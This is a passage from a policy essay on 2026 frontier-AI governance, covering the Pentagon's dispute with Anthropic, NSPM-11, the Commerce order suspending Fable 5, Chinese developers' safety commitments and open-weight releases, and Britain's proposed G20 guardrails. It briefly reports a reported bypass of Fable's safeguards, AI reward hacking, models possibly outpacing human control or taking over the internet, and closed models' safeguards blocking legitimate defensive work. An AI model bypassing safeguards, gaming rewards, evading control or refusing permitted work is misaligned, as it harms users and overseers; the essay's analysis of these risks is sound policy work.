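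The two rulings can coexist because they concern different legal powers, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. The surviving designation restricts the use of Claude by the military, and by its contractors on Pentagon work. Lin's ruling rejected Hegseth's much wider ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic. After the appeals ruling, Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology.

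Neither ruling required Anthropic to remove its limits, and even Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Only one of the measures Hegseth threatened, the Defense Production Act, would have overridden the limits directly. He did not use it, so whether it would let the government strike out a supplier's terms of use remains untested. Making a company retrain a model to perform tasks the model now refuses would go further than overriding those terms.

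### What the other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes and restricted autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It argued that it could also protect its limits by running the models in the cloud with its own safety systems and involving staff with security clearances. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater".

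He had a point about the wording, because the Pentagon can loosen a limit tied to its own policy by rewriting the policy. But OpenAI's technical controls might catch some of the uses that Anthropic's contract forbade, if the Pentagon left the controls in place. Anthropic's contract gave the company no way to detect those uses.

xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work in February. Google, which had once promised the most, reportedly signed a classified agreement in April for any lawful government purpose. The reported text discouraged mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto a lawful operation.

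In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed both promises from its AI principles in February 2025, more than a year before the reported agreement. In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security. No public order from Washington preceded the change. A foreign government that had relied on the promises would have lost that assurance when Google edited its web page.

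### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 Trump made the Pentagon's position in the dispute general policy for national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company is able to block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or to materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval.

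He also ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The order also covers subcontractors. An agency may grant an exception for up to a year if it needs the company for national security, but the agency's head must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

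The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, and the Council on Foreign Relations reads it in much the same way. The text is arguably a little narrower, because it is aimed at a company's *capability* to prevent use, and a contract clause doesn't give a company the technical means to block a use. Lin later found that Anthropic had no such capability once it had delivered a model. Still, Trump also told agencies to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay", and an official who wanted to drop a restrictive supplier would probably find enough support in the memorandum.

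Breaking Defense noted that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was using Anthropic's Mythos model and that the memorandum allowed a waiver for it. So a company whose model is better than the alternatives can keep some government business despite the limits it sets, at least until a competitor catches up. The memorandum also forbids agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance, but this doesn't settle the dispute with Anthropic, which was worried about surveillance that current law permits.

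### When the government was stricter than the company

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It directs officials to build classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks, and the head of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The rest is voluntary. According to the law firm Pillsbury, developers may consult the government about whether a model qualifies, give it access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Officials had until 1 August to design the arrangement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

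An earlier draft of the order would have made a 90-day review compulsory, but Trump rejected it on 21 May because he feared it could weaken America's lead in AI, The Next Web reported. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause in the signed order saying that it must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. On paper, American developers could therefore still release models without permission.

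Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced two models off the market by another means. On the evening of 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

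Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which requires a particular company to get a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed this letter and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce had sent such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein wrote that the government had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

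*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, explains why it is doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the trained parameters that make up the model, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The letter also applied to all foreigners, although the provision it cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries. Commerce could respond that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers. Rozenshtein, who had called the supply chain designation legally dubious, thought the export order at least had a plausible framework. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, while a company called Legion Legaltech challenged it in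 court on 23 June.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Someone, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks said the technique could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also noted that the abilities described in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge.

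Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours with outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The Seoul commitments leave that judgement to the company, but the US government substituted its own. Anthropic still thought the government should have the power to block dangerous models, but it objected that this order had not come through a transparent process and rested on weak technical evidence.

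The government let roughly 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos again on 26 June, and Fable returned to customers on 1 July. Anthropic had trained new filters against the reported technique, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested them. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on procedures for these and future models. He reserved the right to restore the restrictions if the company did not. These promises are firmer than the Seoul commitments because the US government can punish a breach. But Anthropic made them to the US government, and other countries have no evident right to see the reports or complain if they stop.

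OpenAI received no such letter. In June, two White House offices asked it to release GPT-5.6 in stages, and it limited the first release to about 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's own framework did not call for this. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had tested the model known as Sol and found it below the "critical" threshold for cyber risk. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a staff memo in which Altman wrote that staged release was "not our preferred long term model".

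Whether OpenAI could have refused is disputed. Tom's Hardware relayed a report that Lutnick had phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without approval. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when the limits ended in July, a White House official denied that the administration had given a "green light", saying OpenAI didn't need one. That is probably legally correct. But OpenAI had just seen Commerce take a competitor's best models off the market with a single letter, and would have found it hard to treat a request as optional. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the Fable case showed the dangers of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

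### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

While the Pentagon was disputing with Anthropic what Claude could do in war, states were discussing the same question at the United Nations in Geneva. The talks have run since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. States assigned a group of government experts to formulate the elements of an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The United States has generally preferred non-binding measures to a new treaty, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

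The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which permits them if people keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In NSPM-11, Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Crowell & Moring warned that the update could radically change the American approach. The Pentagon sets the limit in both the current and updated versions, and can change it.

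Anthropic's limit was stricter, because it kept Claude out of lethal autonomous warfare altogether. It was also narrower than a ban on such weapons, because it applied only to one company's product. Amodei objected that today's models are not reliable enough, which leaves open the use of a better model later. News outlets did not report him asking for a treaty on autonomous weapons in his Security Council speech. Anthropic and Washington therefore clearly disagree over how the Pentagon may use AI, but they have no recorded disagreement over what the Geneva talks should produce. OpenAI, Google and xAI are closer to the government on use, since their reported terms largely match what the law allows.

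Those terms give the Geneva talks some practical importance for the companies. A contract for "all lawful uses" permits whatever American law permits. If the talks produced a binding treaty and the United States joined and implemented it, the treaty would narrow what the Pentagon could do under those contracts without any company renegotiating. A non-binding text of the kind Washington prefers would not change what the contracts permit.

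### What a foreign government can infer

A company can keep a promise to *refuse* something despite pressure from Washington. Anthropic kept its two limits through a presidential order and a formal designation, though it lost Pentagon business as a result. For a foreign government, this is good evidence of how Anthropic will behave but poor evidence of how the American military will behave, because the Pentagon could buy from companies that had accepted its terms. Google's pledge also shows that a company can drop such a promise without being ordered to.

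The same probably holds for a promise to withhold a dangerous model. The US government did not force a company to release anything to the public in any of the 2026 disputes, and the measures it used could not have done so. Supply chain laws let it stop buying from a company, and export controls let it stop a company from selling. The Defense Production Act is the exception to watch, since Hegseth threatened to use it to force a company to supply the military.

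A promise to *provide* something to foreigners is much less secure. On its face, the June order barred British government testers from the model whose safeguards they had just helped to test. An American company can keep a promise to give a foreign institute early access to its models, or to share information about dangerous capabilities, only while Commerce allows it. The order's legal basis was doubtful, but that offered little protection because Anthropic lost both models within hours and a court challenge takes months.

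Foreign governments may find Lin's ruling useful because, if higher courts uphold it, an American company can publicly disagree with its government about AI without risking retaliation as sweeping as what Trump and Hegseth attempted. But the D.C. Circuit left the Pentagon with a narrower penalty that can still be expensive, and other companies have seen how the disagreement hurt Anthropic.

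## Do Chinese developers promise as much as Beijing proposes abroad?

In the United States, the leading developers ask for more international rules than their government will accept. The pattern in China is less clear. Beijing has founded an international organisation for AI and tells the UN that people must keep control of the technology, but its proposals are mainly about access to AI and contain few specific safety measures. Most Chinese developers have published little about what they would do with a dangerous model. However, Zhipu, the only Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments at the summit itself, has promised more on halting development than its government has proposed to other states.

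### Beijing's proposals on access and safety

The Chinese government announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, where Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). No major Western democracy joined (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share a technology that a few American companies might otherwise dominate.

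Chinese officials repeatedly call for wider access to AI. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a UN meeting in September 2025 that every country should have the right to develop AI and an equal part in decisions about it (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). Xi Jinping made the argument more sharply in Shanghai in July 2026, when he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, probably a reference to American controls on chip exports (Semafor, *Token diplomacy*).

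Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, made the same case at the Security Council on 23 September 2026. He said countries had the right to choose their AI technology according to their own needs and the market, and that exclusive groupings would split technical standards and make systems incompatible. He also encouraged open-source development and said AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. The state news agency Xinhua's summary of his speech, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), gives these points much more space than safety. ABC News reports that he also accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony".

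These proposals serve China's interests. Beijing wants Washington to loosen its chip controls, and Chinese companies make many of the open models that poorer countries could choose. But other governments share the complaint. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the Council that measures taken for safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

On safety, Fu asked states to keep improving their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and to stop terrorists and criminal gangs from misusing AI. He asked for prudence on military AI and said humans must always make the final decision. Beside Trump at the White House the next day, Xi similarly spoke of a responsibility to "ensure that development of AI is always under human control". Hours earlier, Trump had claimed that China also wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. Xi's remark sounds different from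 that claim, but a government could endorse human control without agreeing to any test, limit or inspection.

Beijing has also been reluctant to sign AI declarations written by others. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in early 2026, the Chinese delegation explained its idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence". China then declined to join the summit's declaration, as did the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Xi had been more specific with then-President Joe Biden, when the two agreed that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, described this as the only point on which the two governments had made progress in coordinating on frontier AI.

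Chinese institutions have shown more interest in shared testing than the speeches suggest. In February 2025 China launched CnAISDA, a network it describes as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. In March, Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, told the new standards group he chairs that countries might recognise one another's test results, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI. These steps would make common tests easier to write, but none would oblige a state to test a model before release.

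Translation adds a further difficulty because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, argues that China's understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from the emerging Western one. A Chinese promise of AI *anquan* may be as much about leaked data or politically sensitive content as about biological weapons.

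### The Seoul commitments and their Chinese counterpart

The organisers of the Seoul commitments approached several Chinese companies before the May 2024 summit, but only Zhipu signed there. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined afterwards. In December 2024, CAICT announced a domestic alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, with 17 Chinese signatories including DeepSeek. Sixteen of them had not signed in Seoul. Singer found that the Chinese text closely resembles the Seoul commitments, sometimes using identical language, and thought they had likely inspired it directly. The table compares his account of the Chinese text with the Seoul clauses.

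| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for severe risks | Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Attack the company's own models on purpose to find severe threats (red-teaming) |
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own and explains how it will respond | None |
| Halting | Stop if safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold | None |
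| Transparency | Publish a safety framework and describe any role for outsiders | Tell the government and the public about models' capabilities, limitations and risks |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect trained parameters from theft | More extensive security requirements |
| Open-source releases | No specific clause | Adopt appropriate safety measures |
| Research and public benefit | Study the risks and apply frontier models to global problems | Much the same |

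Suppose a company's red team finds that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the company joined the Seoul commitments, it has promised to stop unless its safeguards work. Under the Chinese commitments, it has largely done what it promised once it has run the test and been open about the result. It may well hold the model back, but it hasn't promised to.

Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. It was still worried about the lasting effects of its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. That explanation is plausible because the government was close to the drafting. The industry ministry oversees CAICT and guides the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the consortium that led the effort. The missing thresholds may therefore reflect the government's caution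 about regulating AI more than the companies' preferences.

### What the developers have added since

Later measures by Chinese developers are mostly narrower than a safety framework. In 2025 Alibaba published a report on how it aligns its models, red-teams them and screens their content, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In autumn 2026, *AI Safety in China* covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance, and curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi models. It also described how DeepSeek tries to stop AI agents from "reward hacking", or scoring well in training without doing the task properly.

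These are useful precautions. In June the White House asked OpenAI for a staged release, and curbs on cyberattacks address a danger governments already face. But a foreign official reading about them would still not know which capability would make Moonshot or DeepSeek withhold a model. Among Chinese developers, only Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have promised, by joining the Seoul commitments, to publish such thresholds and act on them.

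Outside testing supplies some of what the companies leave out. Concordia AI, which runs a platform that monitors frontier models for severe risks, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI set that threshold itself, so no developer has promised to act when a model crosses it.

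Chinese developers' promises and their government's proposals seldom overlap on the five questions used for the American companies. Beijing wants cooperation in emergencies and human control of military decisions, but neither appears in the Seoul text or in Singer's account of the Chinese one. The companies promise to test for severe threats, and Beijing has not asked other states to require such tests. Fu and Xi offered nothing comparable to Zhipu's promise to halt. Few of these differences are gaps in the strict sense, because silence doesn't count as opposition. They are still a practical problem for a negotiator, because hardly any company promise backs up a government proposal, or the other way round. The companies and the government are closest on openness, which the government recommends to the world and the companies practise.

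### What Chinese law covers

Chinese developers may promise little because the state already regulates them, and a voluntary promise would add little on subjects the law covers. China has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and, since August 2023, generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. If a generative AI service could influence public opinion, its provider must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Providers are also responsible for illegal content their services produce, which in China includes many kinds of political speech.

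Voluntary promises have also become law before. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance drew up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer writes that its recommendations became the foundation for the rules on algorithms and deepfakes. The December 2024 commitments could become law in the same way.

By late 2026, Chinese developers had not promised as much on extreme risks as Beijing proposes abroad. China's first national standards on AI security, which officials finalised in 2025, continued to focus on current harms and left emerging frontier risks aside, according to AI Safety in China. The same issue of the newsletter found no rush to pass a general AI law. AI Safety in China also reported that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law later that year added a clause on AI, but the clause falls far short of a rule on when a developer must stop.

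Extreme risks appear instead in official guidance. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, has a national standards committee publish an AI Safety Governance Framework and update it each September. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the regulator has used these updates to keep its influence without rushing new binding rules. Version 2.0, in 2025, discussed catastrophic risks and open-source models in more depth than the first version, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that this version's core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control, and he included humanity's long-term survival among the things it should protect, China Daily reported. Version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, updated the classification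 of risks and added new recommendations, according to Zhang's *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (2026).

Given this guidance, the companies' limited promises are weak evidence that Beijing is indifferent. The regulator flagged loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology in September 2026, and a foreign government that judged Beijing's concern by DeepSeek's promises alone would probably underestimate it. But Chinese officials and their advisers do not all agree. A state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to AI Safety in China. The think tank also found that most AI coding models lacked safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, which suggests that much work remained on more immediate dangers.

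The argument that law takes the place of promises holds for content and deepfakes, but not for biological weapons and loss of control. On those risks, the published rules have no equivalent of Seoul's thresholds, and a developer that ignored the framework would not obviously break any law. Chinese officials could still privately tell a company to hold back a dangerous model, and it would probably obey. Other states can't count on such an order, because they can't know what would prompt it or whether officials gave it.

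### Open-weight models

Many leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours of the US government's order. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control over every downloaded copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of such models, notes that others can also retrain them to get around their built-in safeguards. The developer therefore has one chance to judge whether the model is safe enough, even against techniques that nobody has invented yet.

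The generative AI rules are poorly suited to this kind of release. They regulate services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop AI without offering such a service. Most large developers also run chatbots, so the authorities do assess some version of their models. But assessing what a filtered chatbot will say reveals little about what a skilled user could do with the underlying model after removing its safeguards.

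On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day it overtook Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard. The next day, Xi told the Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", and warned in the same speech about how fast AI was advancing. Xi could raise both concerns without choosing between them, but a developer deciding whether to release the weights of a dangerous model would have to choose.

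So far, officials have let the releases go ahead. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Graham Webster concludes that Beijing did not see the open distribution of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 or Zhipu's GLM 5.2 as an unacceptable risk. He adds that China benefits, since its models have entered workflows around the world and people who build on them may come to view the country more favorably while American companies keep even their older models closed. Webster's conclusion about Beijing seems right, although it doesn't show how closely anyone in government examined the models before their release.

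There are also safety arguments for openness. Clément Delangue told the Security Council that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, his team tried to use closed American models to defend it, but their safeguards blocked the work, so the team fought off the attack with an open model from China. He thought concentrating AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. The episode shows that restrictions can hurt defenders, but not whether the next, more capable model would help defenders more than attackers. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release, with full openness only for models whose risks the developer can credibly show it has reduced. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 may be a step in that direction.

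Beijing's first formal limit on open-weight releases may come from trade law. From June 2026 the commerce ministry led closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

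The draft the ministry published on 16 October was milder than the toughest option. It proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Concordia AI summed up the controls as "not the end of open weight". The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

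The exemption makes sense because an export licence can't recall a model people have already downloaded. It leaves Kimi K3 and its predecessors outside the controls. New models on the restricted list are a harder case. If the exemption covers only what is already public, the first release of such a model would be an export, and its developer would need a licence before publishing it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Officials would then have a formal opportunity to stop an open release, which the generative AI rules do not clearly give them.

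It is less certain whether they would use it for safety. The draft leaves out access through websites and apps, which fits a safety motive because a company can monitor users on its own servers and cut them off. It fits a commercial motive equally well, because a foreign rival learns less from a chatbot than from the model's parameters. The draft is also hard to reconcile with Beijing's diplomacy. Fu told the Council that countries should be free to choose their AI technology, but three weeks later his government proposed to decide which Chinese technology they could obtain. If officials began refusing licences, Chinese developers could end up defending openness more consistently than their government.

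### How far a Chinese company can hold its own position

Zhipu is the best evidence that Chinese companies have some independence from Beijing. It went further than its government at the Seoul summit, signing the company commitments on the first day, while China did not join the ministerial statement on shared risk thresholds on the last. But signing a voluntary text is much easier than resisting an order, and Beijing may not have minded. Most of the other Chinese signatories signed only the later version, which the industry ministry backed and which came out seven months after Seoul.

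Chinese developers can also influence policy when the government consults them. Li Qiang invited Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, to comment on the government's draft annual work report, and the commerce ministry included three developers in its talks on export controls. They may have argued hard for their own interests, but outsiders can't tell, because nothing comparable to Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon has surfaced in China.

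Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were expected to speak at the Security Council's September meeting, but neither appears in later reports' lists of speakers. On 22 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*, relayed a Reuters report that DeepSeek would join OpenAI and Anthropic in briefing the Council. Zhang, in the state-run *Global Times*, reported that both DeepSeek and Moonshot had been invited and would probably speak, and quoted Chinese experts who welcomed this as a sign of Chinese firms' growing role. On the day of the meeting, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*, listed only OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. In Xinhua's account of the session, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Shang and Tan (2026) name the chief executives of those three companies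 and Yoshua Bengio as the invited speakers.

Neither Chinese company appears to have addressed the Council. The reports don't explain why, and the companies may have declined for reasons of their own. As a result, only Fu spoke for China, while the American executives openly disagreed with their government.

Two months earlier, several Chinese technology companies had refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress. Observers said this signalled a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). But at the time of the visit the United States was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models, so a company's lawyers might have advised against the meeting whatever Beijing wanted.

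A foreign government can learn less from a Chinese company's silence than from an American one's, because the Chinese company may not be free to speak. But it may be able to rely more on the Chinese company's published promises. Singer argues that the industry ministry's backing gives the Chinese commitments particular weight, since industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities. Dropping its promise to test for severe threats might therefore be harder for DeepSeek than dropping its promise on weapons was for Google, unless the ministry also changed its mind.

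## How do developers in Britain and France compare with their governments?

Britain and France favour common international rules for frontier AI more than the United States does, and are more specific than China about what those rules should cover, but both have difficulty with their developers. Google DeepMind, Britain's most important developer, belongs to an American company, so the British government may be unable to make it keep its promises. France has a leading developer in Mistral AI, and French ministers have fought in Brussels to spare it the kind of rules they now recommend to the rest of the world.

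### Britain's search for common standards

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to CSIS, the organisers capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, and the summit's declaration had 29 signatories, including China and the United States. Sunak also founded what is now the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, but he argued against rushing to regulate. Britain therefore combined ambitious diplomacy with regulatory restraint at home from the start.

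In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised to end that restraint with binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but it introduced no such bill after winning the election. In February 2025 the government refused to sign the Paris declaration, partly because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance.

Its own proposals were hardly clearer that September, when David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, addressed the UN Security Council. In his speech, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, he recalled that Britain had first brought AI to the Council two years earlier. He warned of new chemical and biological weapons and of unintended escalation between states, but his remedy was mainly "resilience", by which he meant learning to use AI and embedding it safely in society. He welcomed new safeguards in general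 terms and asked nothing specific of the companies.

The government became more specific in 2026. In early July the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, was preparing to call for international guardrails, according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). Andy Burnham, who became prime minister later that month, told reporters before his first UN General Assembly in September that Britain could act as an "honest broker" because of its relations with the European Union, the United States and China, and because of the AI Security Institute's expertise (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

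In his speech to the Assembly, Burnham promised to make AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, and to seek a single set of global principles and standards. Speaking from the same podium hours earlier, Trump had rejected any global scheme. Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'* that Burnham also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. China might doubt that Britain can be an honest broker with such a partnership, but Britain can't broker anything that matters without Washington's trust.

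Miliband, the new foreign secretary, told the Security Council the next day that governments must ensure AI was safe and companies were transparent, and get better at guarding against accidents. Although Britain had no regulation for frontier models, he added, according to Xinhua, that countries would get AI's great benefits only once regulation was in place.

Burnham set out his plan on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

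- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI had already offered. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by committee member Liam Byrne, the prime minister says the experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him intervention was necessary. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chair,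 two days before the hearing.

Burnham's main evidence was a letter from the AI Security Institute. Its officials wrote that they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

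The timetable looks slow given the warning. The institute was to publish proposed standards before the G20 met in Miami in December 2026, and in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister promised full details of Britain's priorities after that meeting. If Amodei's September estimate is right, AI agents could be able to take over the internet at least two months before the leaders meet to sign the compact. Burnham accepted that governments might have to act earlier.

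Burnham's four guardrails also set no limit on the pace of development and no point at which a company must stop. People who can "step in" might halt a model, but Burnham did not say who would decide or on what evidence. Google therefore promised more about halting at Seoul than the British government has asked the G20 to agree to.

### Why Britain has not legislated

Britain has no law on the safety of frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a cross-party group of MPs, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Ministers have no statutory power to obtain a model for testing or to stop its deployment. Developers have no duty to report incidents, and nobody independently verifies their safety claims. Those last two gaps closely match guardrails that Burnham wants the G20 to adopt.

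Another parliamentary committee, on human rights, had called in September for comprehensive AI legislation. The government replied on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing regulators. Ten days later Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a national law, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) found no timetable for such a law. A cybersecurity bill already before Parliament would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and bring data centres under its rules. Burnham acknowledged that the bill did not fully address the wider problems of AI.

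Britain's delay in legislating weakens its bargaining position, because a G20 government that didn't want to require incident reports could point out that Britain doesn't require them either. There is still a reasonable case for waiting. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and the MPs themselves describe those companies as outside Britain's jurisdictional reach. A British law might mainly give them a reason to release models later in Britain or to cooperate less with its testers. The argument about jurisdiction is weaker for a company headquartered in London.

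### Google DeepMind's two governments

Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. The division is still based in London, but Google sells its models and signed the Seoul commitments. Much of the work of meeting a California company's commitments therefore falls to people in Britain.

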